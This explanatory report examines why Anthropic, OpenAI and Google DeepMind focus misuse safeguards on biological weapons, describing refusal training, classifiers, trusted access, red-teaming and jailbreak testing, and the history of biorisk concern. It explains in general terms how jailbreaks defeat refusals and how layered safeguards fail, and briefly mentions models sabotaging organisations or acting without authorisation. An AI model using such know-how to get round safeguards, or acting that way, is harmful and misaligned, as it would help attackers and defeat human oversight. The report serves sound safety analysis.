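# Why AI developers' misuse safeguards concentrate on biological weapons

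## What misuse safeguards are and how developers decide when to use them

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from doing harm with a company's large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some safeguards are part of the model, which learns in training to decline certain requests. Safeguards outside the model include filters on what users type and what the model writes back, checks on users' identities, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. "Misuse" covers only harm that a person intends. Developers treat the risk that a model will cause damage without anyone asking for it as a separate problem, called misalignment, though the same company policies often address both.

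Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) built their strongest misuse safeguards first and most fully against biological and chemical weapons. Whether that priority makes sense depends partly on how safeguards affect ordinary requests and how developers decide which requests to treat most strictly.

### One request through a safeguarded model

When a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, for help with a virology problem, the first safeguard is the refusal training the model has already received. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline and of helpful answers to harmless ones, then reward it for replies rated highly by people or by a second AI system using written principles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards from an industry body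 of AI developers, lists the method's main weakness, which is that it changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A prompt designed to get around the refusals, known as a jailbreak, can still draw out that knowledge, and anyone able to train the model further can undo the refusals.

Refusals alone are fragile, so developers also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that estimate how likely messages to and from the model are to be dangerous. An input classifier scores the user's question, such as one about virology. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it, since an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous reply. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes a design from October 2024 that updates the output score with every token (a word or a fragment of one), so the user does not have to wait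 for a check on the finished text.

If a classifier fires, the request passes from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, which replies instead, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. A simpler system would refuse the request. At launch, the substitute was the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average.

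The virology question would fall back whatever the user's reasons for asking, because virology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. A developer cannot tell from the request alone which the user intends. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of research on snake venom toxins. A user's stated purpose is poor evidence of intent, because a sophisticated attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

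Classifiers also produce false positives, where they block a harmless request, and false negatives, where they miss a dangerous one. Shifting the boundary to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, unless the classifier gets better at telling harmless and dangerous requests apart. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with a boundary so wide that almost all biology questions fell back, because it judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and, in its own tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

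Slower checks run after the user has received a reply. Anthropic's 2024 design uses a lightweight model to screen traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Developers can also look for patterns across many conversations, because a filter that scores one exchange at a time may miss a dangerous project that a user has split into steps that each look benign, sometimes across several accounts. Investigators can ban users they conclude are trying to do harm, and can retrain the classifiers against new jailbreaks they find. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define an abusive pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary researchers.

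A virologist with a legitimate project may also be able to use trusted access, in which a developer relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted. The developer then judges the person making the request rather than the request itself, which may be ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together because they have identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations that pass its checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

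Developers stack these layers because they expect each one to fail some of the time. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if the same trick works against all of them, one in ten still does. Nobody has settled which combination works best, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend one, saying that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

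Developers usually test the layers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors, or outsiders who are paid for each flaw they report, an arrangement the software industry calls a bug bounty. The most serious flaw they can find is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a domain. It is more serious than a trick that works only once because a weapons project would need answers to many questions.

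### Frontier safety frameworks as if-then rules

Running every layer at full strength on every subject would block a lot of legitimate work. Developers therefore reserve the strictest settings for certain capabilities and set out the conditions in advance in a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tracks and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic calls the principle "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model exceeds a set level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the developer should apply stricter safeguards.

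OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have misuse safeguards of a matching standard in place before it releases the model, and must tighten its own security.

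To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided beforehand which scores would be a warning sign. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. If doubt remains, slower studies can follow, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the group reviews the planned safeguards in a separate report and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Because the group assesses capability and safeguards separately, OpenAI can release a model with safeguards even if it judges the model itself dangerous.

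The help that the threshold refers to is called uplift, which means how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that repeats what any library holds provides little uplift, even if the text is alarming. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because a rival already sells one just as capable. However, OpenAI's framework says elsewhere that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model of High capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and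 stay more protective than the other developer.

Developers have found it harder than expected to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as its example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. In September it gave a similarly hedged judgment of Mythos 5.1, which it said could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but probably could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied much the same reasoning to hacking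 in August, announcing that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability, the level above High, in its forthcoming model Astra. In practice, then, a developer may act once it can no longer show that a capability is absent, which is a lower bar than the written threshold.

The "then" part of an if-then commitment is also less firm than the word "commitment" suggests, because companies write these policies themselves and revise them. Since the third version of its policy, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. For known chemical and biological weapons, though, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, trusted access, red-teaming and bug bounties.

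### Usage-policy enforcement and catastrophic-risk safeguards

Frameworks govern only a small part of what developers forbid. The rest falls under ordinary usage-policy enforcement, in which each developer applies its rules on acceptable use through refusal training, monitoring, account bans and, for some subjects, classifiers. Catastrophic-risk safeguards are the measures that a framework calls for. They cover few harms, but for each one the developer sets a threshold, runs a programme of tests and decides about release based on the results. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and leaves lesser harms to its other safety measures. Anthropic similarly separates the catastrophic risks in its scaling policy from the concerns that its Usage Policy and its research on societal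 impacts address.

The September system card, in which Anthropic reported its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows the difference. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compared the model with two thresholds, judged that it met the lower one, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic also ran its standard tests on subjects such as child safety, self-harm and elections. Across its tests of single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic noted that the safety instructions it adds on its own website improved the model's handling of such requests, and it released the model. The scaling policy set no threshold for how large a decline would have been too large, though this one may well have been small.

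Developers can move a harm from one regime to the other. Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, the use of models to manipulate people's views. OpenAI then removed it, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of influence operations. The line between the regimes can also be unclear, as it is for cybersecurity. Anthropic's table of capabilities has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, yet Fable has dedicated safeguards against them, much as it does for biology.

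Biology was the first subject to receive the full set of misuse safeguards. Anthropic developed its input and output classifiers to meet a standard that was primarily about chemical and biological weapons, and put that standard into effect in May 2025. Some other companies have since built their own bioweapon classifiers. Developers may have started with biology because they judged it the most dangerous subject, and they may have been right. They may also have started there because its dangers are the easiest to test. OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely require both a threat of severe harm and tests that closely track the danger. It is also possible that filters suit biology better than other subjects, that governments asked for these safeguards, or that the companies took advice from the same small circle of experts. Several of these explanations could be partly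 true. If assessed risk determined the order, the harms left to ordinary enforcement are the smaller ones, but if measurability or politics determined it, some of those harms may be large.

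## How much of the effort goes to biological and chemical weapons

None of the three companies is known to publish what it spends on misuse safeguards in each domain. The closest thing to a spending figure is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That total combines attacks on the biological and cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divided the work. It also excludes the computing that the attacking models used.

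Any comparison therefore has to rest on proxies. The usable ones are the thresholds a company sets, the subjects its real-time classifiers cover, the tests it runs, the outsiders it pays to attack its safeguards, the users it exempts, and the pages it gives each subject in its safety reports. None of these tracks spending well. A threshold costs almost nothing to write, while a classifier that reads every conversation uses computing power on each one. At Anthropic, nearly all the proxies indicate that biology and chemistry get the most effort, but at OpenAI some now indicate that cyber gets as much or more.

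### Anthropic

The concentration is clearest in Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), published under the third version of the company's scaling policy, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk. One is sabotage by a model inside an organisation that relies on it, and another is automated research that speeds up progress in technical fields, including AI itself. The other two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers known weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups with limited resources, and the other covers novel weapons, made by better-resourced teams, that could do far more damage than COVID-19. No category covers people who use Claude to mount cyberattacks. The report discusses hacking under sabotage, where the concern is that the model itself might plant or exploit security flaws.

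Anthropic's report has 17 pages on known weapons, seven on novel ones, and 45 on sabotage. All of its weapons analysis is about biological and chemical weapons, but they are not the report's main subject, so counting only the misuse pages would give a misleading picture of the company's concerns.

Most of the safeguards fall in the category of known weapons. For its more capable models, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response to new jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model's weights. It also searches for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation. Staff vet by hand the users who are exempt from the classifiers. Weaker models have far fewer safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model under the lighter regime in February, had refusal training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

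For novel weapons, the only current measure Anthropic lists is continued testing of what its models can do, though it may add classifiers later. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low but with substantial uncertainty, so the heavier safeguards seem to be on the smaller risk. However, it made those ratings with the safeguards already in place, which may partly explain the low rating for known weapons. The two categories also overlap in practice. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for both, and that model's classifiers presumably catch some requests about novel weapons too.

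Anthropic's focus on biological and chemical weapons predates its current policy. When it described its planned safeguards in October 2024, it singled out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the misuse it most wanted to prevent. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build such weapons, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The two current weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

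Anthropic also has safeguards in areas where its policy sets no threshold. In August 2025 it announced a classifier for nuclear questions, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and Claude Fable has cyber safeguards. The policy therefore shows which kinds of misuse Anthropic has promised to assess in a fixed way, but not every subject it filters.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework is more even on paper. It tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

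OpenAI's safeguards came into force at different times for different categories. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Until then, for almost seven months, biology and chemistry were the only tracked category in which OpenAI's rules required misuse safeguards. Self-improvement reached High only in November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra.

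OpenAI's tests for its "biology and chemistry" category also focus on biology. The company builds safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but it considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it puts biological tests first and uses the results to rate the whole category. September's Astra card reports four tests for the High threshold, four for the Critical threshold and two that OpenAI is retiring, and all ten are about biology. OpenAI could therefore miss a model that had become unusually good at chemistry alone.

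Nuclear and radiological weapons are a lower priority. OpenAI treats them as a research category, meaning it studies the danger but has set no threshold. It explains why in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise and material that is very hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI writes that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It sorts models into three tiers of CBRN ability and defines the upper two entirely by what a model could do with biological or chemical threats.

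OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the governance framework covers it as "harmful manipulation". That document sets a much lower bar for harm, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but manipulation is the only one of its four risk categories without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely on monitoring after release, because it considers tests before release a poor way to catch influence operations.

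The safeguards that run on Astra, by contrast, suggest equal effort on biology and chemistry and on cybersecurity. OpenAI applies the same real-time misuse monitor to both domains but not to other kinds of misuse, so by this proxy the larger gap is between these two and everything else. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns either subject. If it does, a second model reasons about where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In riskier uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the reply until a further check determines whether the content is harmful. Accounts that set off enough warnings in either subject may face further review, tighter limits or a ban.

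OpenAI is still stricter about biology than about cybersecurity. For users without special access, its monitor may block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, the sort of question a single researcher might ask on an ordinary working day. The comparable restriction in cybersecurity applies to agents searching for vulnerabilities at scale and to chaining several exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws). OpenAI's standard cyber policy allows most dual-use requests, but the company applies a more cautious setting to accounts it considers risky.

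Exemptions are also harder to get in biology. OpenAI's trusted access programme for biological research is for vetted organisations, while its cyber programme also accepts individuals who verify their identity. The standard cyber safeguards are still strict. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders.

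OpenAI's jailbreak tests give some idea of where its training effort went. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against each model, with the outer classifiers switched off, and counted how often the model did not comply.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
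| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Biology went from the weakest subject to one of the strongest, and cyber from the strongest to the weakest. This change supports only limited conclusions, because OpenAI generated the prompts with models trained to beat its earlier systems. The low starting scores partly reflect how effective those models were, and the biology prompts may not have been as hard as the cyber ones. Scores on violence also improved, even though violence in general has no threshold in OpenAI's framework, so some of the improvement evidently came from training that was not specific to the tracked categories.

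OpenAI reports more outside testing of Astra's biological safeguards than of its cyber safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested both the model's biological capabilities and its safeguards. With safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's cyber capabilities, but OpenAI reports no comparable score from it for the cyber safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI does not name them or break down their work by domain.

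This outside testing can change what OpenAI releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the next flagship model, which SecureBio first received on 26 October. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's biological misuse benchmarks, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all, and the model went on sale on 17 November. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the outer layers had masked a fault in an inner one.

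### Google DeepMind and the three companies compared

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has one misuse level each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These levels don't single out biology, and they give manipulation a status that it doesn't have at Anthropic or OpenAI. But they don't show which filters Google runs on Gemini or how strict those filters are. The evidence that developers concentrate on biology therefore comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

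The table gives thresholds and working safeguards for those two companies, and thresholds alone for Google DeepMind.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Two thresholds, shared with chemical; real-time classifiers; bug bounty; exemptions for vetted users | High and Critical thresholds, shared with chemical; real-time monitor; outside safeguard tests; access for vetted organisations | One level for all CBRN weapons |
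| Chemical | Same thresholds and classifiers as biological | Same thresholds and monitor as biological; no chemical tests among those that set the rating | Same level as biological |
| Radiological and nuclear | No threshold in the current policy; nuclear classifier announced in 2025 | Research category with no threshold | Same level as biological |
| Cyber | No threshold; dedicated safeguards on Fable | High and Critical thresholds; same monitor as biology; access for vetted organisations and individuals | One level |
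| Persuasion | No threshold; usage-policy enforcement | No threshold; monitoring after release | One level |

### What the proxies leave out

Several of these measures are less independent than they look. Anthropic describes its chemical and biological safeguards at length because its policy requires it to report on those categories, so the page count partly duplicates the threshold count. The company may be doing a great deal of cyber work that its Risk Report isn't designed to cover. OpenAI uses one monitor for two domains, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effort goes to each.

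Page counts are a particularly weak measure of effort. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that the biological capabilities of OpenAI's November models fill 16 pages, from 7 to 22. But a new test takes more explaining than an established one, and OpenAI had several new ones to explain. In one of them, Bio-Probe, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. By contrast, about 50 pages of the September card, by OpenAI's table of contents, deal with whether Astra behaves as intended and whether people can monitor its reasoning, and the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts only on page 71.

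The number of tests can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reported eight current biological tests for Astra and six automated cyber ones, which suggests that biology gets somewhat more effort. One of the biological tests is a set of 322 written questions about virology. OpenAI's experts also supervised Astra as it tried to break into real software, with help from up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on one build of a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. A single trial like this may well take more staff time and computing than a whole written test, but a count of automated tests leaves it out.

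Companies also withhold details on purpose. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out material that could help attackers. OpenAI keeps its biological scenarios private for the same reason, although it has shown them to selected outsiders. The public record may understate the work on biology more than on any other subject, since instructions for testing a safeguard can come close to instructions for doing what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

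### Where the concentration has weakened

Cybersecurity overtook biology in OpenAI's ratings in September 2026, when Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In biology it stayed at High, the level OpenAI had first applied 14 months earlier, because it missed the provisional threshold on all four current tests for Critical ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the same ratings for the two models OpenAI released in November. He doubts that either deserves a Critical rating in biology, but says he is not confident.

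The higher rating led OpenAI to focus Astra's safeguards on two cybersecurity dangers: an attacker using the model against critical systems, and the model causing damage by acting without authorisation. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model is rated Critical, so the company encrypted Astra's saved versions and monitored how staff used the model. A High rating in biology requires misuse safeguards only before a model's public release, so by this measure OpenAI's strictest requirements now apply to cybersecurity.

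OpenAI's specialist products have also become more evenly split between biology and cybersecurity. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life-sciences model with its own access scheme and biological safeguards. A week later, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it announced a model that finds and confirms security flaws, with access for trusted defenders.

The change is harder to see at Anthropic because the company has added cyber safeguards without adding a cyber threshold. Its biological filters have become narrower since it retrained Fable 5's classifier in August, but Anthropic did not attribute this to a lower estimate of the danger. The company's policy, as amended in May 2026, still sets misuse thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

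## How biological weapons became the standard example of catastrophic misuse

Governments worried about biological weapons long before AI chatbots existed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces the international rules to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a response to the weapons of the First World War, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Those treaties bind states, but later rules also responded to much smaller attackers, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

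### The argument before chatbots

By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writers on biosecurity and on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) already had an argument for ranking engineered pandemics among the most serious dangers. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so the number of people it kills doesn't depend on how much the attacker can make, as it does with explosives or nerve gas. Biotechnology also keeps getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people each year could make such a pathogen. If both points hold, a small group could one day kill millions of people, which otherwise takes something like a state's nuclear arsenal.

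In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, subtitled a 2022 paper "Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics". Both were expert judgments that did not depend on any test of a language model.

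COVID-19 killed many millions of people, which strongly supports the point about contagion. The evidence for the point about access is weaker. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a series of steps that starts with an intention and an idea and ends with growing, testing and releasing a live agent. Information helps mostly with the early steps. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical experience, and some estimates suggest that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

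### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

The best-known early AI experiment on weapons of mass destruction concerned chemical weapons. It grew out of a 2021 Swiss security conference on how people might misuse new technology. Fabio Urbina, of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three co-authors took drug-design software that normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. They changed it to favour toxicity instead. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* recounts that within six hours the software had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons.

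King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper, co-written by one of the college's academics, a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. By contrast, Von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) called the fear unreasonable and said the world already has enough chemical warfare agents.

His objection has some merit. The software produced predictions, and the team did not make the molecules. An attacker who already has known agents to choose from gains little from a longer list, because the hard part is producing and delivering an agent. The experiment did show that a small change could turn a medical tool to harmful use. However, poisons don't spread from person to person, so it added nothing to the argument about pandemics. The software was also a specialist's tool rather than a chatbot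 that anyone could use.

### How biology moved to the front in 2023

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and more than 50 took part. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, lists twelve areas of risk, including weapons, false information, privacy and economic effects. The weapons section covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together and doesn't rank biological weapons above the others.

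The weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. They found that the model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. They thought this would help people without scientific training the most. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have hindered an attacker, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon.

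Testers had different impressions of GPT-4. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent about ten hours with it, said she "didn't think it was that scary" (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*). Another tester was more worried, but about chemistry. He told the *Financial Times* that there was already a significant risk of people "doing dangerous chemistry" (Murgia, 2023).

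OpenAI said it had chosen what to test by looking at risks already seen in language models and at subjects users were showing interest in. It added that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The testers produced new evidence about weapons, but existing concerns had influenced OpenAI's decision to test for those risks.

Pandemics became the main subject in June 2023, when *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described an exercise from an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people without advanced scientific training had an hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots refused only occasionally, and they suggested four possible pathogens and gave general guidance on how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues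 concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

That conclusion went well beyond what the exercise showed, as the team partly acknowledged. They called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and noted that the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. They also judged that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice through the process. Peppin and colleagues later pointed out a more basic problem. No group tried the same task without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the hour's work the students could have done with an ordinary internet search.

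Esvelt, who had made the case about access the year before, conceived the exercise and drafted the paper. The exercise therefore illustrated his existing belief more than it tested it. It did show that refusal training at the time was weak, a finding that didn't require a comparison group.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, explained more carefully how a chatbot might contribute to such misuse. It distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems that specialists use for tasks such as designing proteins. A language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the user didn't know to ask about. One hypothesis about Aum Shinrikyo's failure is that its lead scientist didn't understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A good tutor would have corrected that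 mistake. According to the paper, it was still unclear whether the chatbots of 2023 could teach such subjects better than a search engine.

#### Anthropic's tests and Amodei's warning

By then Anthropic had spent six months on its own study. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023, reports that the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing a model without the monitoring used on its public products. In most areas the model only occasionally gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, but in some areas it did so often. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought the resulting danger was "likely small today" but growing fast, and expected serious risk within two or three years if developers did nothing.

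Anthropic described biology as a "test project" for a method it hoped to use on many subjects. It had therefore picked biology before it had the results. Anthropic said the experts' findings were sensitive and gave few details, so outsiders couldn't check how strong the evidence was. The project also produced some of the earliest biological safeguards. Anthropic found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that classifiers made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert information an attacker would need. It had already put both into its public model.

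Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the warning to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them. He considered misinformation and bias already present, and loss of control over AI systems a longer-term danger. He expected that in two to three years people would be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction through hacking, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology".

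Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the time could supply parts of it only "incompletely and unreliably". By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates imply that effective computing power was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. Extrapolating from this progress, Amodei said that if it continued, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" unless developers added safeguards.

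That last step was the weakest, because growth in computing power made it likely that models would improve but couldn't show when they would become reliable enough to help with a weapon, or whether missing knowledge was what held attackers back. The audience still found the warning persuasive. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported concern among both Democrats and Republicans. Four days before Amodei testified, AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House that named biosecurity and cybersecurity as subjects for testing.

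#### The first frameworks

The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic issued that September turned the warning into a rule. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe. The policy's example for ASL-2 was a model that could give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to be useful.

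A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic named CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as misuse risks. It made biological weapons its "first area of effort" and planned to work on the others soon afterwards.

The policy explains the choice only briefly. Anthropic concentrated on the catastrophes it thought likely to come first and, among those, on the ones it expected it could assess reasonably well. It acknowledged that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic. Anthropic had examined biology first, and that red-teaming gave it some reason to worry, but it had no comparable study of other weapons or of cyberattacks.

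OpenAI started with a more even list. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, it said it would track cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models that could replicate and adapt by themselves. It also called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent". The trial version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted on 18 December, kept essentially the same four categories. OpenAI wrote that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It had grouped some risks partly for practical reasons, such as assigning specialists to each category, and it called its risk levels speculative.

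OpenAI singled out biology and chemistry only once, when it said that letting people with basic training create CBRN threats would require drastic action, especially in those two fields, because the materials are easier to get. This is the older argument about access, and OpenAI cited no test result for it. So in 2023, both companies chose their categories mainly by judging what future models might do.

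### Weak evidence and a shorter list in 2024

The studies that followed gave the concern little support. Researchers compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and in these early studies they generally found no statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published work in December 2024 and concluded that it didn't support the popular concern and that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from idea to attack instead of concentrating on information.

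Anthropic and OpenAI kept biology in their frameworks even though most of the public evidence at the time weighed against prioritizing it. This was defensible, because a threshold is meant to be in place before a model has the ability it covers, and a test of GPT-4 is weak evidence about models two years newer.

Anthropic's list became shorter. The company's first policy named cyberattacks alongside CBRN weapons as a form of catastrophic misuse. By May 2025, version 2.2 had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but only an "ongoing assessment" of cyber operations. Anthropic left out persuasion because it thought the subject was not yet understood well enough.

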